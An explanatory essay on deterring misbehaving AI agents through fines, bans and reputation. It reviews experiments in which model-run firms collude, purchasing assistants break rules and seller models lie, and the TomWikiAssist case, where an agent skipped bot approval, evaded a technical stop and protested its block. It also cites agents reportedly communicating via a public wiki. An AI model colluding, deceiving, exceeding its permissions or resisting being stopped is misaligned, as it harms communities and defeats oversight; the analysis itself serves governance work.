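### Markets in which fines changed behaviour

In other experiments, penalties clearly did affect language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a model told to maximise profit, decided how much of two goods to produce. Such firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one good to the other. The researchers ran the market 90 times without any rule, 90 times with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 times with enforcement. In the enforcement runs, a program monitored production and moved from warnings to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit. As a last resort, it suspended a firm for several rounds.

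Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion, and two firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

These firms fully met the deterrence condition. They sought profit, and the fines reduced it. They kept notes between rounds, and before each decision they received a notice of whether they were under review and what they stood to lose. The notices also included instructions for getting back into good standing, so some of the improvement may have come from this advice rather than from deterrence. The program checked for concentration and specialisation in production, which were also the study's measures of collusion. Firms could have learned to avoid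 those patterns while keeping profits up, and profits did remain above the competitive level.

A similar experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had a weaker result. Firms chose prices instead of quantities, and the same language model, prompted to act as a warden, set the fines. The fines, which amounted to a few percent of total profit, generally had little effect, and with some instructions to the firms they brought no improvement. The two papers measure fines differently, but collusion may well remain profitable for a firm that pays so little.

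A penalty's effect depends on whether it grows with the harm, as well as on its size. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) bases one of its penalties on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles at, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A week's block on Wikipedia resembles a fixed fine, since the penalty is the same whether an agent made one bad edit or a hundred before anyone noticed.

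*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a model that acted as a seller and was told to lie as often as it could without being penalized. It misjudged the limit and lied far too often. Harm to buyers was 0.24 to 0.35 on the paper's scale when the penalty grew with each excess complaint, and 0.52 to 0.71 when the penalty applied only after complaints crossed a threshold. The threshold let the seller profit between penalties.

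### When a small fine makes things worse

Unlike the market experiments, which punished agents repeatedly, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested only the threat of punishment. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants with instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation required them to use a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no penalty. Others described a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, or larger fines, up to $7,200, with likelier audits.

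The small fine often reduced compliance, whereas according to Becker's account it should have little effect and a large fine should deter violations. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the assistant chose a certified supplier. It covers the six models that a small fine affected most when the prompt stated the regulation as a plain fact.

| Model | Regulation "requires" it, no penalty mentioned | "Requires", small fine | Regulation stated as a fact, no penalty mentioned | Stated as a fact, small fine |
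|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Each figure comes from at most 25 trials and could be off by about ten points either way, but most of these falls are much larger than that. When the regulation "required" certification, Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% compliance without a stated penalty to 34% with the small fine, and back to 100% with the large one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often once there was a fine for it, because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Some models seem to treat a small fine the same way. But GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under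 the "requires" wording, with or without the small fine.

Adding to the prompt that another company had been fined also raised compliance sharply in some models. Under the small fine, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash, but it barely changed for GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall. A public log of sanctions could therefore deter some agents that read it, even if they have never been sanctioned themselves.

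Other pressures could easily outweigh the penalty. With the small fine and the regulation stated as a fact, a user's mention of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. The assistants seldom broke the rule out of ignorance, since they mentioned it in 96% of violations across all the experiments.

### Games in which players punish each other

Economists use public goods games to study punishment among people. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who keeps all 20 ends up with 12 more tokens than if they had contributed them, so a punishment has to take away more than 12 to make contributing the better choice. When people can pay to punish those who contribute little, contributions usually rise.

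Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Teo argues that these models pick a way of playing that suits the type of game and then stick to it. Their contributions stayed flat or rose where people's decline, and they did not turn selfish in a round they knew was the last. If Teo is right, punishing them in one round would probably do little to change what they contribute in the next. These are fairly small, older models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

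Reasoning affects whether models will take part in a system of punishment. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models often stayed out of the sanctioning institution and free-rode on other players' contributions, while some models without reasoning joined it and cooperated. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) covers games in which players must give something up to punish unfairness. According to the summary in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), models punished less in these games when they reasoned. A community that left enforcement to reasoning agents might find that few were willing to make that sacrifice.

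### Why the results differ

The agent's stated goal explains more of the disagreement than anything else. The goal of Bracale Syrnikov's firms was profit, which sanctions reduced. The purchasing assistants' goal was to save their company money, and a large enough fine would have cost the company money. Anchor's goal was conflict, and a sanction led to more of it.

The purchasing experiment shows that the response to punishment also depends on the model, but the model probably doesn't explain Anchor's behavior. Grok 4.1 Fast was among the models that responded most to a peer's fine. The town's ten agents ran on a later Grok model, and nine of them seldom offended.

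Deterrence also works better when the agent can see what it will lose by breaking a rule. The firms made one kind of decision and saw a notice about penalties with it every round. Anchor chose among 39 tools, and losing Influence affected it only indirectly, by lowering its pay for work it might not have planned to do. A software project is more like the town in this respect. A maintainer can threaten to close an agent's submissions, but whether the agent treats that as a loss depends on its prompt, which the maintainer usually can't read.

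The agent MJ Rathbun was instructed to get fixes into scientific software, so losing access to a project should have mattered to it. But its persona file also contained the line "Don't stand down", which makes giving way to a threat look like failure. The published record doesn't show which instruction would have had more effect, because Shambaugh chose not to ban the agent.

A maintainer can at least choose the wording of a rule. In the purchasing experiment, ten of the twelve models complied every time when the rule said "requires" and mentioned no penalty, and several complied less often when told the penalty was small and unlikely. Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the penalty figures out of rules for such models. Although the rule in their experiment was in the agent's own instructions, which carry more weight than a stranger's contributing guide, a guide that says "we do not accept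 this" still seems safer than one that adds "and repeat offenders may receive a warning".

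## Why banning an account may not stop the agent

A ban can work even on an agent that has no memory and no fear of punishment. But it blocks only an account, and the operator can connect the same agent to another one.

### From detection to return

Someone has to notice an agent's misconduct before the community can ban its account. Volunteer patrollers review every new Wikipedia article, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an account of one agent's time on the site in the newsletter The Wikipedian. Patrollers therefore soon see the work of an agent that writes whole articles, but an agent that makes small changes to existing pages could go unnoticed for longer.

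An editor who notices the edits then has to work out who made them. This is easy for a single account, since each page's history lists who made every change, but it is much harder to show that two accounts belong to the same party. Wikipedia's editors publicly investigate suspected "sockpuppets", extra accounts that one person runs under false pretences, often after a ban. In *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, Mantzarlis (2026) recommends these investigations to journalists as a source of leads.

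In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that it had traced attempted edits from earlier that year to agents run by OpenAI (Greig, 2026). It would say only that OpenAI "likely" operated other agents that had left notes on a public writing tool. A volunteer administrator has to make such judgments much faster and with less access to the servers' records.

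A blocked offender can return only if someone opens another account. Banned people have to open one themselves or pay somebody to do it. An agent's operator can open one for it, and some agents could probably do so alone. *This apparently unsupervised machine*, an article by the consultancy Digitalis, describes how TomWikiAssist's operator set up an email address for the agent and left it to work out the rest of the sign-up.

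If a new account appears, the volunteers have to notice it and connect it to the banned one. Whether returning was worth the trouble depends largely on how long that takes.

### When a return pays

A return pays when

b × T > c

Here b is the daily benefit of a working account after running costs, T is the number of days until the community detects and blocks the account, and c is the cost of preparing a new one.

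Suppose someone edits Wikipedia articles to include links to a shop, and each link is worth a dollar. The table compares a person who does this by hand with an automated agent. All figures are illustrative.

| | Person | Automated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Links added per day | 10 | 50 |
| Benefit per day (b) | $10 | $50 |
| Days until detection (T) | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit before the next block (b × T) | $30 | $50 |
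| Cost of a new account (c) | $40 | $1 |
| Result of returning | Loses $10 | Gains $49 |

The person spends two hours, valued at $20 an hour, choosing a new name, switching networks and making enough harmless edits to look like an ordinary newcomer. To break even, the person's new account would have to last four days, while the agent's would have to last about 29 minutes. The agent comes out ahead even though the volunteers catch it three times as fast.

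Most of the difference comes from the price of the account. If the agent's new account also cost $40, the operator would gain only $10 by returning, and at $60 the operator would lose money. The benefit of returning also matters. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline against AI-written text, says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor.

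Working fast also attracts attention, so an operator may earn more with a slow agent. If the agent added only ten links a day and went unnoticed for twenty days, it would earn $200 before the block. The operator could also run several accounts at once, and blocking one would not affect the others unless somebody noticed that they were related.

A community can reduce b, the benefit to the offender, by undoing the offender's edits as soon as it finds them, since a link that nobody sees is worth nothing to the shop. It can also shorten T, the time before it bans an account, or raise c, the cost of replacing one. Losing the old account's standing adds to c only if that account had any.

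The condition assumes that someone is weighing whether returning is worth the effort. A vandal with a grudge may come back even when it isn't. An agent may do the same if it has a standing instruction to edit Wikipedia and treats the block as another obstacle to the task.

### How banned people come back

Ryan McGrady, a researcher and long-time Wikipedia volunteer, analysed two decades of the site's moderation records. In Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), he describes changes in volunteers' behaviour that seem to put article quality first while making it harder for the site to recruit and keep newcomers.

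He connects these changes to a growing workload. The English Wikipedia has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010, but it grew from one million articles in 2006 to more than seven million in May 2025. The number of administrators, who issue the blocks, fell from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800, and not all of those are active. With fewer administrators watching more articles, a returning offender can probably expect a longer T. If the volunteers compensate by being more suspicious of new accounts, this also harms honest newcomers.

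Ban records can't show how often banned people return, because a successful evader looks like any other new editor. Researchers can study only the evaders who were caught. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which the second belonged to someone already banned under the first. The second account tended to resemble the first in its username, the pages it edited and the language it added. People come back for the same reasons that got them banned, which makes them easier to recognize. The sample may exaggerate the resemblance, though, because people who returned with new interests and a new writing style were less likely to be caught.

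Some people have been paid to evade Wikipedia's controls. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, a column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) discuss a New York Times report on the people Jeffrey Epstein hired to improve his image. The team ran networks of sockpuppet accounts to get changes past administrators. The columnists are sceptical of the claim that the team also tried to hack administrators' accounts, because the Times gave no details. In terms of the condition above, a rich client made b large enough to cover a high c. An automated agent lowers c, so returning could be worthwhile for someone with far less money at stake.

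### Which clues survive a new model or a new host

A banned person who returns still has the same habits, but an agent can return on a different model or a different host (the computer and network it runs on). The table shows how this should affect four clues that moderators use. These predictions are based on how agents are built, not on tests of agents that returned after a ban.

| Clue | After a change of model | After a change of host | Main weakness |
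|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Changes, at least in part | Stays | Unrelated agents on one model write alike |
| Hours and pace of editing | Mostly stay | Stay | The operator can change the schedule |
| Network address | Stays | Usually changes | A proxy can disguise it without any move |
| Choice of pages | Mostly stays, if the instructions do | Stays | Many editors share an interest |

Wikipedia's editors have become good at recognising the style of language models, and a group of them founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 and wrote a guide to the signs of AI writing. Editors can use those signs to tell that a model wrote a paragraph, but not whose agent submitted it. A turn of phrase shared by two human editors may be good evidence of a sockpuppet, but unrelated agents may share many phrases because they run on the same model. An agent's writing would also lose some of its old style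 if its operator switched models.

The timing of an agent's activity depends mostly on the program that starts it, so it should stay much the same if the model changes. The matplotlib agent's 59 hours of activity would have looked odd on any model. But timing only helps identify operators who don't bother to disguise it. The Wikipedian points out that an agent can easily match a human editor's pace and volume, which makes it hard to catch with Wikipedia's existing rule against bot-like editing.

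Residential proxies, services that pass traffic through ordinary home internet connections, have made network addresses less useful. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot, or how I learned not to worry*, the notice of a talk at a 2026 hackathon, describes these proxies as a new kind of challenge for Wikimedia's engineers and community. The wiki of OpenWrt, an open-source project that makes router software, received requests from a huge number of home addresses in many countries. Baptiste, in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, found them "extremely difficult to rate-limit or block". Both complaints concern programs that copy pages, not agents that edit them. An agent that edits through such a service would be just as hard to trace, and a moderator who blocked its address might only lock out a household.

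The pages an agent edits are probably the most durable clue. A block seldom changes the operator's purpose, so a new account will probably edit much the same pages. This clue is also the most similar to those that exposed the human evaders. It proves little on a popular subject, where many people edit the same pages, but an agent focused on an obscure company would be easier to recognize.

### TomWikiAssist

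In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety and long-term forecasting and wrote several new articles. The account belonged to Tom, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-powered financial models. He told reporters that "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). According to the agent, Jacobs gave it a general direction, and it chose the articles and published them without his review.

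Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent admitted what it was and put a notice on its user page only after this warning, though some reports praise its openness. The agent blogs as tom-assistant, and in *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026) it conceded that it should have disclosed this at the start. It also said it had fixed faulty citations the same day another editor pointed them out.

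The news site ForkLog reports that Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval. The agent later admitted that it had skipped the approval process because it disliked the slow pace, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

Accounts of the timing differ. Wikipedia adopted its general ban on AI-written text on 20 March 2026, after the block, although an older guideline already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Malwarebytes dates the ban to March 2025, well before the block. The agent wrote in a post dated 7 March that the warning had come "today", but The Wikipedian dates the warning to 6 March. The agent probably edited for a week at most before the volunteers caught it, since The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026)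 both put its first edits in the first week of March. In another post, which Gizmodo quotes, the agent said that it had been editing "for weeks".

A blocked editor can normally still write on the account's talk page. Within a week, Lebleu used that page to ask the agent what its purpose was, and whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to itself. The agent answered at length and named its operator. The Wikipedian says that nobody had asked for the name, while the agent describes being asked repeatedly who ran it. The Wikipedian also reports that an editor tried twice to stop the agent by technical means. The first attempt worked, but the second failed after the operator had apparently changed the agent's code.

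The agent responded with a formal complaint against that editor. It objected to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, as uncivil. It called the attempt to stop it harassment, and argued that asking who operated it was an attack on a private individual. Because of the block, it could not post the complaint on the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to post it there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

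The agent took the dispute elsewhere. In *The Interrogation*, a post dated 12 March, tom-assistant (2026) called the block "fair" but objected that the editors had barely mentioned its edits and had questioned it about itself. The post did not mention the complaint the agent had filed. The agent also wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent gave it sympathetic advice. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* brought the story to a wider audience later that month.

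The protest may not have been entirely the agent's own idea. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. In *Tom's Blog*, tom-assistant also describes a publishing procedure in which each draft waits 24 to 48 hours before Jacobs reviews it. The stated purpose is to prevent angry posts after a rejection, with the matplotlib agent's attack given as the example to avoid. If Jacobs and the agent followed this procedure, he read the protest before it was published.

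Even after the ban, Jacobs didn't seem to think anything had gone badly wrong. He called it an "overreaction". In an interview excerpted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was "surprised how upset some people got", though he also said he was trying to empathise with them.

### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent at the administrators' noticeboard. The account, HermeneuticMind, was making AI-generated edits to various articles through residential proxies, and it ignored warnings. It then stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. The main source for the case is a short report in The Wikipedian, which does not establish who ran the account or even that it was an agent.

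With Tom, the editors had a disclosure, a stated purpose and an operator who would talk to them. Digitalis describes the discussion on Jacobs's talk page as friendlier than the one with his agent. The editors had nobody to talk to about HermeneuticMind, and its proxies would have made it hard to connect a second account to the first.

Tom's case also gives other operators a reason not to disclose their agents, if they care only about keeping their accounts. The agent admitted what it was and soon lost its account. The editors had good grounds for the block, since disclosure does not replace bot approval.

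### What the two bans achieved

Blocking Tom stopped it from editing under that account, and losing the talk page ended its argument with the editors on Wikipedia, but the agent kept running. The index of its blog, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), lists sixteen posts above *The Interrogation*, apparently all newer.

No published report says that Tom returned to Wikipedia under another name, but the block may be only part of the reason. The press had named Jacobs by the end of March, and editors would have easily traced a new account writing about the same subjects to him. He had also set the agent to work out of interest in the results, not for money, and he may have tired of the dispute.

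Blocking HermeneuticMind may have prevented nothing, because the account was already inactive. There is no report of that agent returning either, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence here that it stayed away. An operator who hid the first account would presumably hide a second, so the agent could have returned undetected.

People fear that these two agents could return under new names, but no such return has been documented. One editor in Wikipedia's discussion of AI agents was willing to bet that anyone taking part could build an agent that edited the site undetected. The closest documented case did not involve an account ban. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents in training at OpenAI that made about 13,000 edits to a dormant German wiki in one week of June 2026, two weeks after a moderator had cleaned up their earlier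 posts. Willison presumes they stopped only because OpenAI shut them down.

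## Why reputation weakens when names are cheap

An agent that returns under a new name after a ban loses whatever standing its old name had earned. How much this matters depends on how the community treats newcomers. If members trust a new name as readily as an old one, the offender can drop a name with a bad record and return under a clean one without penalty, which is called whitewashing.

People escaped bad reputations by starting over elsewhere long before AI agents existed. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too. At last report, she was telling another group that she was dying of AIDS.

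AI agents can make up names even more easily. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines agents on a wiki that required a username but gave no guidance on choosing one. The agents produced 1,201 names, mostly from stock pieces such as "Open", "Agent", "Research" and "Scout", and 94% of the pieces had appeared in an earlier name. An editor could have learned very little from such a name and would have had trouble telling a returning agent from a new one.

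### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Friedman and Resnick model a large community whose members meet in random pairs, round after round. In each meeting, both members choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. After every round, a fraction α of the members leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Anyone can look up what each name has done and take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed member from a newcomer.

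If names were permanent, a simple rule would deter cheating: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheater would lose more in the next round than they had gained. But when people can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this loss by returning as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

The community could instead punish everyone by permanently ending all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats. A new name wouldn't help the cheater then, so in theory nobody would cheat. But a single mistake, such as a mistyped key or a dropped connection, would also end cooperation permanently, and so would one malicious member. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds doesn't solve the problem, because in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

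Making newcomers "pay dues" does work. They must accept worse treatment before the community trusts them. In the model, a newcomer cooperates with an established member, who is allowed to cheat in return, and the newcomer then counts as established. A member who breaks the rules gets no more cooperation under the old name and has to start again as a newcomer under a new one. Friedman and Resnick give the examples of eBay sellers, who might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and Magic card traders, who expected the newcomer to send a card first.

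In large communities with free names and a small but steady rate of mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

The proof in Friedman and Resnick's 1999 draft starts from the fact that a cheater can always come back as a newcomer in the next round. To discourage this, established members must be better off than newcomers by more than a member gains from cheating. Established members who cooperate with each other are already doing as well as they can together, so the community has to create most of the gap by treating newcomers badly. The least wasteful way is to let established members exploit newcomers, because established members then gain some of what newcomers lose. Letting newcomers start with low-stakes dealings and build up slowly wastes more, although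 it sounds kinder.

Charging genuine newcomers for offences they didn't commit seems unfair, but charging dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little in a large community. Mistakes would trigger the dues almost every time, and one more offence would hardly change the total. A would-be cheater could therefore ignore the effect of their own cheating on the dues they would face.

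### A worked example

The following example simplifies Friedman and Resnick's model. It leaves out mistakes and assumes that newcomers are so rare that an established member hardly ever meets one. Each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, a member stays for another with probability d, which corresponds to 1 − α in the full model.

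If the community treats newcomers as equals, a member can expect these totals:

Stay honest: 1 + d + d² + d³ + …

Cheat once and return: 2 + d + d² + d³ + …

Cheating is better by 1 whatever the value of d, and the member can do it again in the next round.

Now suppose that a newcomer must accept one exploited round, at a cost of 1, before others cooperate:

Stay honest: 1 + d + d² + d³ + …

Cheat once and return: 2 − d + d² + d³ + …

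The totals differ only in the first two terms. Honesty is at least as good when

1 + d ≥ 2 − d, so 2d ≥ 1, so d ≥ 1/2.

The cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, so cheating brings no net gain on average when the probability of another round, d, is at least 1/2. Under the same condition, it is worthwhile for a genuine newcomer to join, since −1 + d + d² + … is then at least zero.

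One exploited round is enough only because cheating brings in just 1 more than cooperating. If it brought in 5 more, a community with d = 0.9 would need four such rounds. But honest newcomers have to go through these rounds too. With d = 0.9, a newcomer who faced seven would expect to lose more than they could ever recover, and would do better not to join.

For an AI agent, d is the chance that its operator will want to use the community again. An operator who runs an agent on one project for months has a high d. An operator who starts an agent to get a single change accepted has a d close to zero, and dues on the next account don't deter them because they don't plan to open one.

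### What the dues cost a community

If full cooperation is worth 1 per member per round, Friedman and Resnick's ceiling is

1 − α / (2 − α)

The proof holds when α, the share of members who leave each round, is below 0.3. At 1% turnover, the ceiling is 0.995, so the dues barely reduce the community's payoff. The ceiling falls to 0.947 at 10% turnover and 0.857 at 25%. At 10% turnover, exploiting newcomers in about 58% of rounds is enough to deter cheating.

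Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, reached a similar conclusion about networks where users share resources and some take without giving. Penalising all newcomers worked in many of the situations they modelled, and it badly hurt performance only when turnover was high. AI agents could easily bring such turnover to communities that have been fairly stable. If many operators start a new agent for each task, most accounts a maintainer meets will be new, and suspicion of newcomers, which used to affect a few people, will apply to most submissions.

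Experiments with people support the theory, but they also show that reputation still has some effect when people can easily change names. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) compared two laboratory markets, one of which let sellers erase their ratings and start over. In that market, buyers trusted sellers less and were especially wary of new ones, and sellers were less trustworthy. Buyers still made money on average, and Wibral found signs that sellers behaved better than they would have without a reputation system.

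*The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups* reports three similar experiments, in which reputation reduced dishonest trading whether or not traders could change identities. When traders had to keep their identities, reputation greatly improved the market but brought little extra benefit to the traders with the best records. A good record was worth more to its owner when other traders could abandon bad ones. This fits the dues theory, in which a good name is valuable because people with new names are treated poorly.

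The wariness can do lasting harm in a community built on goodwill. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies that discovered one member, supposedly a 15-year-old girl, had been deceiving them for months. Many parents stopped posting. The group then asked members for information so that a coordinator could check that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

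### Entry fees and once-only identifiers

A community can charge an entry fee for each name instead of treating newcomers badly. A cheater then has to pay again for a new name, so members can risk trusting newcomers. The fee wastes less than bad treatment because somebody receives the money. If the community divides the fees among its members, a person who stays for an average length of time gets the whole fee back. However, people who expect to leave early would get back less than they paid, and some people may stay after they have lost interest just to collect their share.

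Giving the money to charity would avoid that, but a fixed fee still affects rich and poor differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, members stay for ten rounds on average, and a wealthy member minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee of 10 would cancel out everything a poor member could hope to gain from ten rounds of cooperation. The wealthy member would feel the same fee as a loss of 0.1, which is less than the 1 gained by cheating once. Any fee high enough to deter the wealthy member from cheating would keep the poor one out.

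A bond is easier on honest members than an entry fee because they get it back unless they misbehave. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds only in a footnote, because someone has to judge whether a member broke the rules. An entry fee needs no judge, which they considered an advantage because internet users often distrusted central authorities.

The preferred remedy is a once-only identifier. An intermediary checks each person's identity and gives them a single pseudonym for each community, which they can't replace if they ruin its reputation. People may still use ordinary, replaceable names, but other members refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Anyone who wants cooperation therefore has to use the once-only name, so members no longer need to mistreat newcomers. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes and excludes nobody for lack of money.

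The intermediary doesn't have to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice writes her new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which Alice takes out and shows to the community. The intermediary could still guess her pseudonym if a new name appeared just after her request, so she should wait before using it.

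It is also hard to decide how much a single identifier should cover. If it covered every software project on the internet, a bad record would follow its owner everywhere, but so would the record of everything else they did. The scheme also assumes that each person is one player. An operator can copy an AI agent, so an intermediary would have to count operators rather than agents. A person could still get several pseudonyms by borrowing friends' identities, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to lend theirs.

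### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheater gains the same amount whether it is well known or obscure. In reality, people trust a well-regarded agent with more, so it can steal more. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this difference.

One model represents an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level F is how good the agent's ratings are, and the depth M is how much evidence supports them. Five stars from three customers would give a high F and a low M. Together, F and M determine v(F,M), the amount of business customers entrust to the agent in each period. Business grows with both numbers, and an increase in F adds more business when M is high.

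In each period, the agent either does the work honestly and earns a fee f on each unit of business, or seizes a share θ of the business and starts again with a worse reputation. Starting again costs κR, which includes the technical set-up and the expense of winning customers back. The market may also require a stake, which is money deposited in advance and forfeited after proven misconduct. The stake is a share κS of the business handled, and each unit of money locked up in it costs the agent a in lost earnings elsewhere. Leaving out the cost of effort, the payoffs for one period are:

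Honest work: f·v − a·κS·v

Seizing the business: (θ − κS)·v − κR

A better reputation increases v, which appears in both lines. A higher v raises the agent's current and future fee income, so the agent has more to lose. It also raises the amount the agent can take today.

To see which effect is larger, suppose that the best possible reputation brings in $10,000 of business a month. The agent can earn a 5% fee on that business or seize half of it. There is no stake, and a restart costs $1,000. For simplicity, an agent that restarts gets only $100 of business a month from then on, and reputation otherwise stays the same. The table compares the total value of each choice for a patient agent, which values next month's income at 95% of this month's, and an impatient one, which values it at 80%. The figures are illustrative.

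| Agent | Business per month | Stay honest | Seize and restart | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | $3,000 | $3,000 | $595 | Honest |
| Patient | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,095 | Honest |
| Impatient | $3,000 | $750 | $520 | Honest |
| Impatient | $10,000 | $2,500 | $4,020 | Seize |

The patient agent has more reason to stay honest as its business grows. The impatient agent behaves well while it is small, then cheats once customers trust it with enough. Until then, a customer who looks only at the agents' records sees the same spotless history for both.

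Gatta and colleagues derive a general condition for the case in which reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f / (1 − β)

where β is the weight that the agent gives to the next period. The right-hand side is the total value of all the fees that the agent would earn on one unit of business if it stayed honest forever. In the example, this is 1 for the patient agent and 0.25 for the impatient one, while θ is 0.5. The condition concerns only the direction of the effect. Temptation can grow with reputation and still be too weak to make cheating worthwhile, as it is for the impatient agent with $3,000 of business.

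An operator's plans affect β much as they affect d in the earlier example. If the operator intends to switch an agent off at the end of the month, the agent's future fees are worth little, and if it has a long record, it can exploit that reputation for gain before it is switched off.

### How large a stake has to be

A stake can make up for an agent's lack of interest in the future. To find the size needed when the agent considers only the current period, compare the two payoffs. Seizing the business pays more when

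(θ − κS)·v − κR > f·v − a·κS·v

Collecting the terms that contain v gives

[θ − f − (1 − a)·κS]·v > κR

and solving for the stake gives

κS < [θ − f − κR/v] / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is largest when v is, so the agent with the best possible reputation needs the largest stake. The threshold that covers every agent is therefore

[θ − f − κR/v(1,1)] / (1 − a)

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, κR = 0.1, v(1,1) = 1 and a = 0.02, this comes to 0.35/0.98, or about 0.36.

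This example uses the values from the table, with $10,000 of business as 1 and a 2% cost on money locked up in the stake. An agent that handles $10,000 a month would have to put up a stake of about $3,571. If it seized the business, it would take $5,000, lose the stake and pay $1,000 to restart, which leaves $429. If it worked honestly, it would earn $500 in fees and lose $71 on the locked-up money, which also leaves $429. An agent with $2,000 of business needs no stake, because the $1,000 it could seize would all go to restarting.

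The calculation omits what happens after the current month, when an honest agent keeps its customers and a cheater has to find new ones, so it can greatly overstate the stake needed. For example, the patient agent in the table stays honest without any deposit. The calculation also omits the effort of honest work, and that effort makes cheating somewhat more attractive.

Gatta and colleagues solved the full problem numerically for a market in which an agent could seize 70% of its business or earn a 6% fee. They measured the share of all possible reputations at which cheating was the best choice. This share generally fell as the stake rose, and also fell when agents gave more weight to the future. In one set of calculations, with slowly changing reputations and stakes of up to 0.3, a large enough stake eliminated cheating. The one-period formula gives a stake of 0.61 for the same market.

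A small stake is enough when reputations take a very long time to build, because a cheater who restarts goes a long time without a good one. If an agent could rebuild a convincing record within days, it would lose much less by restarting, and the stake would have to be larger. As reputations changed faster in the calculations, the simple condition for when reputation tempts also no longer held in every case.

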